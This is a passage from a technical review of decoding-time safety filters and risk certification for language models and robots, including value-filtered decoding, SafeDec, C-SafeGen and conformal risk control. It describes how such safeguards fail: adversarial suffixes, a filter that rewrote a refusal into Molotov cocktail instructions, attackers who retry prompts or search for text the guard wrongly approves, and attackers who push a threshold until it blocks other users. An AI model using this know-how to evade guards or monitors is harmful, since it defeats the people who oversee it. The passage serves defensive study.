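In the reference model, the safe "While" answer is twice as common as the safe "Sure" answer, and rejecting whole answers keeps that ratio. *AdapTrack* (2025), a method for constrained text generation, likewise aims to keep the relative probabilities that the language model gave any two valid outputs. The token filter can't do this at any threshold. At η = 0.2 both openings pass, so "Sure" keeps its 60% even though most of the answers that begin with it are unsafe. At η = 0.5 "Sure" fails, so the filter removes its safe answers along with the unsafe ones.

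Staying as close as possible to the reference model at each token doesn't keep the whole answer as close as possible. In this example, rejecting unsafe answers gives a KL divergence of 0.80, while the token filter gives 0.95 at η = 0.2 and 1.20 at η = 0.5.

The exact correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the answer will end safe. This gives 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 for "Sure" and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 for "While", which restores the ratio of one to two. Value-filtered decoding estimates the chance of a safe ending but uses it only to pass or fail a token. This makes the filter less sensitive to small errors in this estimate when it is far from the threshold, but causes the distortion in the table.

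The distortion also appears when safety doesn't need to be predicted. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that must write valid code or database queries. In its example, a model writes five binary digits at random. The valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so each should appear 1/17 of the time. A filter that only removes invalid next digits lets the model start with 0 half the time. The only valid way to finish is then 00000, so that string appears 1/2 of the time instead of 1/17.

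Computing the exact correction requires summing the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is usually impractical, as *GrammarRL* (2026) also notes. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate it from 1,000 sample outputs per grammar. Averaged over their grammars, the best versions reduced the KL divergence from the exact distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of that from plain filtering, and took at most 1.25 times as long. A similar correction for safety would need well-calibrated predictions, which the classifier in value-filtered decoding doesn't provide.

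Rejecting whole answers also makes no false interventions if the safety check on finished answers is correct, because the system keeps every safe answer as written. In two of the test datasets, about 86% of ordinary answers were safe. If every prompt had that pass rate, the system would need to draw 1.16 answers on average to find a safe one. It would need many more for prompts that the model nearly always answers unsafely. Token filtering, unlike this method, can display text as the model writes it. Still, rejecting and redrawing complete answers is an obvious alternative, and Einbinder and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

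### Dead ends

A dead end is a point where every possible next token fails the threshold. With exact predictions, the filter can reach one only at the first token, if the model answers the prompt unsafely however it begins. Later dead ends are impossible because the prediction for a partial answer is the average of the predictions for its possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If that average is at least η, some next token must also reach η.

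This logic does not hold for a learned classifier, which might score an opening at 0.6 and then score every continuation at 0.1 once the next word makes the danger plain. The filter has already accepted the opening at that point. Value-filtered decoding keeps only one partial answer, so it can't switch to another as InferenceGuard's search could.

The published algorithm tries up to 40 draws for each token. If all of them fail, it uses the highest-scoring one, so it can return an answer that broke the threshold, and it never abstains. Some of these failures happen by chance, when an acceptable token exists but none of the 40 draws finds it. The fallback rate was below 10% at most settings. At the strictest setting on one dataset it rose to 68%, and doubling the number of draws to 80 didn't lower it, which suggests that those failures happened because no acceptable token existed, not by chance.

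### What the experiments found

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method with Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B, on prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. The classifier is a small network that takes the language model's hidden state as input. They trained it on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 answers each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled these answers safe or unsafe, and also judged the test results. The researchers agreed with its safety labels on 91% of a sample of 280 answers.

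The table shows results for different targets, with up to 40 draws per token. Without the filter, 84% of answers were harmless on HH-RLHF and 86% on BeaverTails.

| Target for false interventions | HH-RLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful | HH-RLHF: unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | BeaverTails: helpful | BeaverTails: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85.2% |
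| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31.0% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

At the 5% target, where the guarantee is most useful, the filter made no measurable difference to safety. On HH-RLHF, it changed about 17 answers in 100, and at most about 4 of those should have been false interventions. This suggests that it detected and changed most of the 16 unsafe answers but that most of the new versions were still unsafe, though this is a rough estimate because it combines separate measurements. A low threshold removes only the worst tokens, so the answer can continue in much the same direction with scores just above the threshold.

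Clear gains on both datasets required a target false-intervention rate of 45% or more. The measured rate stayed close to the target, so at 45% on HH-RLHF, the filter changed about 38 safe answers per 100 prompts, while the number of harmless answers rose by 9.5. That is about four unnecessary changes for each extra harmless answer, which is hard to call selective. However, many of the changes may be minor, and the other methods changed every answer.

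The experiments compared value-filtered decoding with ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS, all using the same classifier. Controlled decoding multiplies each token's probability by exp(λ × predicted safety). CARDS accepts or rejects tokens at random, and is more likely to accept those with higher scores. At the same level of safety, value-filtered decoding kept its answers much closer in meaning to the reference model's than any of the other three methods did. Its balance of safety and helpfulness was similar to or somewhat better than theirs on two datasets, and no better on PKU-SafeRLHF.

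The judge that scored helpfulness was told to count an answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, even if that was a crime, and to count refusals and safe alternatives as unhelpful. So on dangerous requests, part of the drop in helpfulness is what the operator wants.

Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the classifier's scores. Value-filtered decoding was safer than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. They take this as evidence that it copes better with errors, but the test doesn't show that, because they ran controlled decoding at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting they had tried. For scores between 0 and 1, this setting changes the relative probability of two tokens by at most 22%, so noise could hardly affect controlled decoding. On PKU-SafeRLHF, noise lowered the harmless share from 93.5% to as little as 85.0% for value-filtered decoding, while controlled decoding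 never fell below its starting 79.5%.

In some of the published examples, the filter works as intended. When asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, Mistral gave advice on planning a heist without the filter, but wrote about learning to appraise jewellery with it. However, a false intervention can make a safe answer unsafe, as well as spoil its style. In another example, Mistral had declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, but the filter changed the wording partway through the refusal, and the new answer described how to make one.

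### SafeDec: a written rule for a robot

*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) filters the actions of robots that move around indoors. The robot's policy is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "find a mug", and assigns a probability to each of a few actions, such as moving forward or turning. The method predicts where each action would put the robot, checks the resulting path against a rule, and adjusts the probabilities before the robot moves.

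The rules are in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measured quantities must behave over time. For example:

> G (distance to the stairs > 0.5 m).

G stands for "globally" and means the condition must hold at every moment. The logic also defines a robustness for each path, which for this rule is the path's smallest distance from the stairs, in metres, minus 0.5. A path whose closest point is 0.6 metres from the stairs has a robustness of 0.1. If the robot then moves to 0.4 metres from the stairs, the robustness drops to −0.1. A negative robustness means the path breaks the rule.

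SafeDec has two variants. Hard constrained decoding gives zero probability to any action that would break the rule. Robustness constrained decoding, the softer one, adds

> β × exp(a × robustness)

to the logarithm of each action's probability and then rescales, where a and β are settings. Here is an invented case in which the robot is 0.6 metres from the stairs, with a = 1 and β = 10.

| Action | Robustness | Policy alone | Hard variant | Softer variant |
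|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | −0.10 | 60% | 0% | 23% |
| Move sideways | 0.05 | 30% | 75% | 49% |
| Turn on the spot | 0.10 | 10% | 25% | 28% |

The softer variant still breaks the rule almost a quarter of the time here. It also favours turning over moving sideways because turning leaves a larger margin, even though both are allowed. Kapoor and colleagues keep the forbidden action available in case the prediction is slightly wrong and the action is safe.

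### SafeDec's results with three policies

Kapoor and colleagues tested three navigation policies, SPOC, Flare and PoliFormer, in simulated homes. They used four rules: stay out of certain areas, stay inside permitted areas, don't enter one area before visiting another, and don't return to an area after leaving it. They also tested a standard safety filter, which replaces any forbidden action the policy chooses with a default action such as turning on the spot. The table averages their results over the four rules, with 200 runs for each.

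| Method | SPOC: rule kept | SPOC: task done | Flare: rule kept | Flare: task done | PoliFormer: rule kept | PoliFormer: task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 77.5% | 80.9% | 74.4% | 81.1% | 75.8% | 81.1% |
| Standard filter | 100% | 70.4% | 100% | 72.3% | 100% | 69.3% |
| Hard variant | 100% | 72.6% | 100% | 74.5% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Softer variant | 93.9% | 77.1% | 87.0% | 78.4% | 90.5% | 78.3% |

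The hard variant never broke a rule, but it completed six to eight percentage points fewer tasks than the policy alone. It did 0.5 to 5 points better than the standard filter because it falls back on the policy's next choice, which is more likely to be useful than the standard filter's fallback of turning on the spot. With 200 runs, a difference of that size could be chance in any single comparison, but the hard variant did better in all twelve.

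The softer variant recovered about half or more of the lost task success, but it broke the rule in 6% to 13% of runs. That rate might be acceptable for a rule that keeps a robot off a clean carpet, but not for one that keeps it away from a staircase.

### Problems that remain without a learned safety model

Checking a rule takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second per step, and the result is objective. But the check depends on SafeDec's prediction of what an action will do, which uses a simple model of motion and assumes that the robot's position is known. When Kapoor and colleagues added random errors of about 5% to each forward step and 3% to each turn, the share of runs that followed the rule fell only slightly. Errors could be much larger if the floor is slippery or the robot's position estimate is wrong.

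Filtering one action at a time also causes the same distortion as filtering tokens. Kapoor and colleagues define their ideal as the policy's own distribution over whole runs, restricted to runs that keep the rule. The hard variant only approximates this, because it keeps any action that doesn't immediately break the rule, even if the action leaves few good ways to continue. For example, under the no-return rule, the robot may leave a room that contains the mug it is looking for. Leaving doesn't break the rule, but the robot can then never complete its task.

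Dead ends, where every action breaks a rule, are unlikely in these tests because the robot can nearly always turn on the spot. A drone or car moving at speed can't, and by the time one action would break a rule, all the others may too. Kapoor and colleagues don't specify what the decoder should do then. Avoiding such situations requires either planning several steps ahead or a value function that predicts violations, which reintroduces a search or a learned model.

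This kind of filter can't enforce rules like "Eventually return to the charger", which sets no deadline, so no single action ever breaks it. SafeDec leaves out such rules. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) also uses signal temporal logic, but looks for the smallest change to the policy's action probabilities that reaches a chosen level of satisfaction.

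Finally, SafeDec needs someone to write a rule that covers the harm. Kapoor and colleagues wrote rules about fragile and dangerous objects for SafetyChores, a benchmark that measures safety violations with its own "safety cost". For a policy already trained to be safe, the hard variant cut the safety cost from 0.205 to 0.015, while task success fell from 86.5% to 82.0%. For Flare, the safety cost fell only from 0.192 to 0.115, so more than half of the measured harm remained even though the decoder blocked every action it predicted would break the rules. Either those predictions were wrong or the benchmark counts harms that the rules leave out, and the published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

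## C-SafeGen: certifying how often the selected output is unsafe

An operator can test a system to find an upper limit on how often it returns unsafe outputs, which neither a written rule like SafeDec's nor a threshold on a learned score provides. The operator runs the finished system on held-out prompts, has someone label each returned output as safe or unsafe, and counts the unsafe ones, called violations.

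If the true violation rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 prompts is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1%, this is about 4.9%, so an operator who sees none can rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. With 5 violations in 500 prompts, the observed rate is 1% and the upper limit is about 2.1%, because a system with a higher rate would produce five or fewer violations less than 5% of the time. Certifying a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a violation.

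The test uses only the outputs the system returns, so it covers mistakes by the filter and the ranking together. The result applies only to the system as tested. Drawing more samples can raise the unsafe rate, so an operator who tests at N = 16 can't assume the same limit at N = 256.

### Choosing a threshold from the test results

Operators usually want to use the same test to choose the threshold. Each threshold is then an option with its own average reward and violation rate. Kim and Jang give the simplest rule: estimate each option's probability of a violation, drop those whose estimate exceeds a tolerance ε, and take the best remaining option. If none remain, the rule is to report that the problem has no solution.

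They tested it on sequences of actions such as medical treatments, where a violation means exceeding a limit. In a simulation of sepsis patients with a limit of 12 treatments, a rule that checked only the average number of treatments selected a strategy that exceeded the limit 42.7% of the time. With ε at 20%, their rule selected one that exceeded it 12.6% of the time. But that strategy's survival rate was 26.6 percentage points below that of the best strategy whose average was within the limit, compared with 3.5 points below for the strategy selected by the average-only rule.

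The rule relies on estimates, and an option can pass because its estimate happens to be too low. When Kim and Jang estimated costs from limited samples, the chosen strategy's true violation probability was above ε in up to 47.9% of cases. They therefore add an allowance for sampling error:

> δ = √(log(2K/η) / 2n),

where K is the number of options, n is the number of independent samples and η is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 17 options, 349 people and η = 0.05, δ is about 0.10. A tolerance of 20% then guarantees only that the true probability is at most about 30%.

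K appears in the formula because each extra option is another chance for a bad one to look good. Suppose an operator tries 20 settings, all with a true violation rate just above 1%, on 300 prompts each. Each setting has about a 4.9% chance of producing no violations. If the tests use separate prompts, the chance that at least one setting looks clean is about 63%. An operator who keeps that setting and reports a 95% upper confidence limit of 1% is wrong, because the true rate is above 1%. Reusing the same prompts makes the results overlap, which usually reduces the problem but doesn't reliably remove it.

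The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% chance of error by the number of settings. With 20 settings, each is tested at a 0.25% chance of error. If none of the selected outputs for 300 prompts is unsafe, the certified limit is then 2.0% instead of 1%. Certifying a limit of 1% takes 597 prompts with no unsafe selected outputs.

### Learn then Test and conformal risk control

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a general method. For each setting, the operator calculates a p-value, which is the largest chance that a setting with a violation rate above the limit would do at least as well as this one did. The method certifies the settings with small enough p-values as a group, so with 95% confidence none of them is over the limit. The operator can then pick the certified setting with the highest reward, even if the reward estimates come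 from the same prompts. If no setting passes, the method returns none.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the Bonferroni correction. The operator orders the settings before looking at the data, normally from strictest to loosest, then tests each in turn at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

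Conformal risk control, which value-filtered decoding uses to limit false interventions, has a weaker guarantee and a simpler rule. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, pick the loosest threshold at which

> (violations + 1) / (prompts + 1) ≤ the limit.

The added 1 counts the next prompt as a violation, which is the worst case. The method keeps the violation rate within the limit on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A particular calibration set can still produce a threshold that is too loose.

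Here is an invented test of five thresholds on 500 prompts, with a limit of 2%.

| Threshold | Average reward | Violations | p-value | (violations + 1)/501 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.8 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.4% |
| 0.90 | 6.5 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.6% |
| 0.85 | 6.9 | 4 | 0.028 | 1.0% |
| 0.80 | 7.2 | 7 | 0.22 | 1.6% |
| 0.75 | 7.3 | 10 | 0.58 | 2.2% |

An operator who looks only at the observed rate would choose 0.75, where the rate is exactly 2% (10 violations in 500). Conformal risk control gives 0.80. Learn then Test gives 0.85 with fixed-sequence testing, which stops when 0.80 fails, and 0.90 with the Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value of at most 0.01.

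The difference between the two guarantees matters here. Conformal risk control accepts up to 9 violations in 500, and a threshold with a true rate of exactly 2% would meet that condition about 46% of the time. An operator who calibrates once and serves millions of people would probably want the 95% guarantee. (The p-values in the table are exact for yes-or-no labels. The formula in *Learn then Test* also handles graded losses and gives about 0.08 for four violations, so it would reject 0.85.)

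The table counts an abstention as safe. If the system abstained on half the prompts at 0.85, its 4 violations would be 1.6% of the 250 answers it gave, and the 95% upper limit for those answers would be about 3.6%. Before setting the limit, an operator has to decide whether it applies to the violation rate across all prompts or only across answered ones.

### A stricter threshold can make one prompt less safe

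Conformal risk control also requires that, for each prompt, tightening the threshold never turns a safe result into a violation. A filter on a single answer meets this condition because a stricter threshold can only replace the answer with a refusal, but constrained best-of-N can fail it by switching to an unsafe answer. Suppose the highest-reward answer is safe and has a safety score of 0.85, while the runner-up is unsafe but the safety model mistakenly gives it 0.93. At a threshold of 0.80, the system returns the safe answer. At 0.90, it removes that answer and returns the unsafe one.

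Without this condition, *Conformal Risk Control* shows that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the operator set. The paper's remedy is to count a prompt as a violation at a given threshold if the system returns an unsafe answer at that threshold or any stricter one. In the example, the prompt would count as a violation at 0.80 even though the returned answer was safe, so the remedy can force a stricter threshold than necessary. Angelopoulos returned to the problem in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026). Learn then Test doesn't need the condition, so it is the safer choice for a system that ranks.

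### C-SafeGen: checking one claim at a time

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026; presented at NeurIPS 2025) combines this kind of test with a method that checks text as the language model writes it. The method splits an answer into claims. A claim is a stretch of text that meets a minimum length and ends where the model assigns a high probability to a full stop or a new line.

After each claim, a guard model such as Llama Guard 3 reads the prompt and the text so far, and assigns a probability to "safe" and to each category of harm. The system subtracts the highest harm probability from the probability of "safe". If the difference is at or below a backtrack threshold, the system deletes the claim and writes it again. Suppose the guard assigns 0.70 to "safe" and 0.25 to "violence", the highest harm probability. The difference is 0.45, so the system rewrites the claim if the threshold is 0.5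 and keeps it if the threshold is 0.3.

(Kang and colleagues describe a threshold of 1 as strict enforcement and 0 as ordinary generation. Under their formula, though, a threshold of 1 would reject every claim, and at 0 the system would still reject claims that the guard considers more likely harmful than safe.)

The system stores its computations for the claims that passed, so it only has to redo the rejected one. If it gets stuck, it adds random noise to the language model's stored computations, or hides or shuffles parts of them, to produce more varied text. The published algorithm has no limit on the number of attempts and no rule for abstaining. Like value-filtered decoding, it filters without ranking, because it has no reward model.

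### The claimed output distribution

Kang and colleagues claim in a theorem that, without the added noise, the method produces the same distribution of answers as sampling complete answers and rejecting those that the guard flags. They assume that if the guard flags a partial answer, it would flag every answer that continues from it.

The theorem is wrong in general, for the same reason that filtering tokens differs from filtering complete answers. In the example with "Sure" and "While", if the opening is one claim and the rest is another, both openings pass the guard, and the system then rewrites the second claim until it is safe. So "Sure" keeps its 60% share of the answers, whereas rejecting complete answers cuts it to 33%.

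The mistake is in how the proof adds up the ways to reach an acceptable claim. Suppose the model writes a particular acceptable claim with probability v, and the guard rejects a fraction u of all attempts. The system can write that claim on the first attempt, or after one rejection, or after two, and so on. The total probability is

> v + uv + u²v + … = v/(1 − u).

The proof mistakenly multiplies every term by an extra 1 − u and gets v. After "Sure", where the second claim is unsafe three times out of four (u = 0.75 and v = 0.25), the system ends with the safe claim every time, not 25% of the time as the proof's result implies. To get the distribution in the theorem, the system would have to restart the whole answer after each rejection, which takes much more computation. The mistake doesn't affect C-SafeGen's limit on risk, which comes from testing the system as it actually runs.

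### The risk bound

C-SafeGen measures the risk of an output as 1 minus the guard's probability that it is safe. Kang and colleagues average this risk over a calibration set and calculate an upper limit from the average, using the same formulas as Learn then Test. If the average risk on 500 prompts were 0.05, the limit at 95% confidence would be about 0.075. In a second theorem, they apply the Bonferroni correction to certify several configurations of the backtrack threshold and other settings at once.

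The bound assumes that the calibration prompts and future prompts are independent draws from the same source, and that the guard and the language model don't change. The guard doesn't have to be accurate for the bound to hold, because the bound limits the guard's score, not the rate of real harm.

As written, the theorem also appears to guarantee that each output's risk is below the limit with high probability. But the proof only limits the average risk, so individual outputs can still have a risk far above the limit.

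### What the experiments found

The researchers tested C-SafeGen on harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, using Llama-3.1-8B and a model the paper calls Llama-3.1-13B. To make the requests harder to refuse, they added strings of text that a search program had optimised to break each model's safety training. They compared C-SafeGen with ordinary generation and four defences: a reminder to be safe, a trained safety prompt, a decoding method called SafeDecoding, and best-of-10 ranked by safety.

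C-SafeGen had the lowest average risk on both sets of requests and with both models. Its certified limits were also the lowest and were generally close to the measured risks. In a separate test with a target of 0.10, the measured average risk stayed below the target for every certified configuration. Higher backtrack thresholds gave lower and more consistent risk. The paper doesn't state the number of calibration prompts or the confidence level, so readers can't recalculate the limits.

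Best-of-10 took more than 40 seconds per request and had a higher average risk than C-SafeGen, which took about 7 seconds, or under 5 with stored computations. If best-of-10 wrote its answers one after another, each took about four seconds, so C-SafeGen with stored computations took roughly as long as writing one or two answers. C-SafeGen saves time by going back after a bad claim instead of finishing ten answers. Its risk is probably lower in part because it can rewrite a claim many times, whereas best-of-10 has to return one of its ten answers even if all of them are unsafe.

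As with InferenceGuard, the same guard model guided the writing and scored the results, so harm that the guard misses doesn't appear in the figures. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guard's quality and coverage. They didn't measure helpfulness, so the experiments don't show how much the rewriting reduces it.

### Who labels the violations

An operator can certify a more meaningful rate by having people label the calibration outputs. Suppose the guard approves all 300 outputs but reviewers judge 6 of them unsafe. The 95% upper limit is then about 3.9%, compared with 1% using the guard's labels alone. If reviewers catch only 80% of unsafe outputs, a 1% limit on the rate they find means a limit of about 1.25% on the true rate.

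Kim and Jang tested how large this kind of error can get before their rule fails. They deliberately underestimated the cost of every strategy and counted how often the rule chose one whose true average cost was over budget. It never did when the estimates were 10% too low. It did so 0.7% of the time when they were 30% too low, 9.2% at 40% and 33.1% at 50%. The rule tolerated moderate errors because the strategy it picked by mistake was often still within budget. A safety model's errors may be harder to tolerate, because they can be largest on the outputs that an operator most needs to catch.

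### Rare topics and repeated attempts

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as a loss averaged over the distribution of test cases. This average can be low even if the system fails seriously on a rare topic. Suppose 1% of prompts are about suicide and the system answers half of them dangerously. Those answers add only 0.5 percentage points to the overall rate, so the system could still meet a 1% limit. A calibration set of 300 prompts would contain about three about suicide. To certify a 1% limit for suicide prompts alone, the operator would need 299 of them without a violation.

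The prompts also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of 30 requests give much less evidence than 300 separate requests, because a system that handles one wording safely will often handle the others too.

A low average rate of unsafe outputs gives little protection against people who look for failures. If a request produces an unsafe output 1% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Attackers can also search for prompts that produce unsafe outputs much more often. The added strings in the C-SafeGen experiments came from a search against the language model alone. An attacker who also searched for text that the guard wrongly approves would be sending prompts unlike those in the calibration set, so the limit wouldn't apply.

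### When the prompts change

Changing the prompt template can also invalidate a certificate. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a model answers a question only when it is confident enough, with a risk limit of 0.10. The researchers set the confidence threshold with one prompt template, then switched to one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the risk rose to 0.203. Recalibrating the threshold with the reasoning template lowered the risk to 0.067. Switching to a more formal template kept the risk under the limit, at 0.078. The test measured wrong answers rather than unsafe ones, but it shows that an operator who edits the model's instructions should recalibrate.

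Recalibrating after each change works only if the operator notices the change. The alternative is to keep adjusting during use. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) studied methods that predict an upper limit for the next output's risk score. A violation occurs when the actual score exceeds that limit. They had GPT-2 continue 4,000 text openings, scored the results with a toxicity classifier, and grouped the openings into four bands from mild to toxic, so that moving to a new band changed the risk sharply. The target violation rate was 10%.

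A limit set once at the start gave 14.4% violations just after a change of band. Recalculating the limit from recent outputs reduced the rate to 11.4%, and also making the limit more cautious after each violation and slightly less cautious otherwise reduced it to 9.5%. The researchers' own addition, which gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, made very little difference. An existing method called DtACI, which combines several speeds of adjustment, did as well or better in most settings.

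The adjustment's guarantee holds for any sequence of prompts, even one chosen by an attacker. With the settings in this experiment, the violation rate after T outputs is within 46/T of the 10% target, or within 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 outputs. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a week with many violations can be offset by excessive caution later.

The same argument works for a safety filter, though Opoku and Banahene didn't apply it to one. Suppose the safety threshold starts at 0.80 and the target is 1% unsafe outputs. The system raises the threshold by 0.0198 after each unsafe output and lowers it by 0.0002 after each prompt that doesn't produce one. If the threshold goes above 1, no answer can reach it, and the system refuses everything until the threshold comes back down. The number of unsafe outputs in T prompts is then at most 0.01T + 11, whatever prompts users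 send.

To use such a rule, the operator has to learn about every unsafe output immediately. A classifier could report them that fast, but the system could then have used the classifier to block those outputs. Human reviewers and user complaints take longer and miss cases. The NeurIPS abstract of *C-SafeGen* describes an extension to prompts that arrive one after another, with a proof that it can bring risk to any desired level over time. The October 2026 text omits this extension and lists online certification as future work.

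Attackers could also use the adjustment to block other users' prompts. In the example, 11 unsafe outputs in a row would raise the threshold above 1, and the system would refuse at least the next 89 prompts, no matter who sent them.
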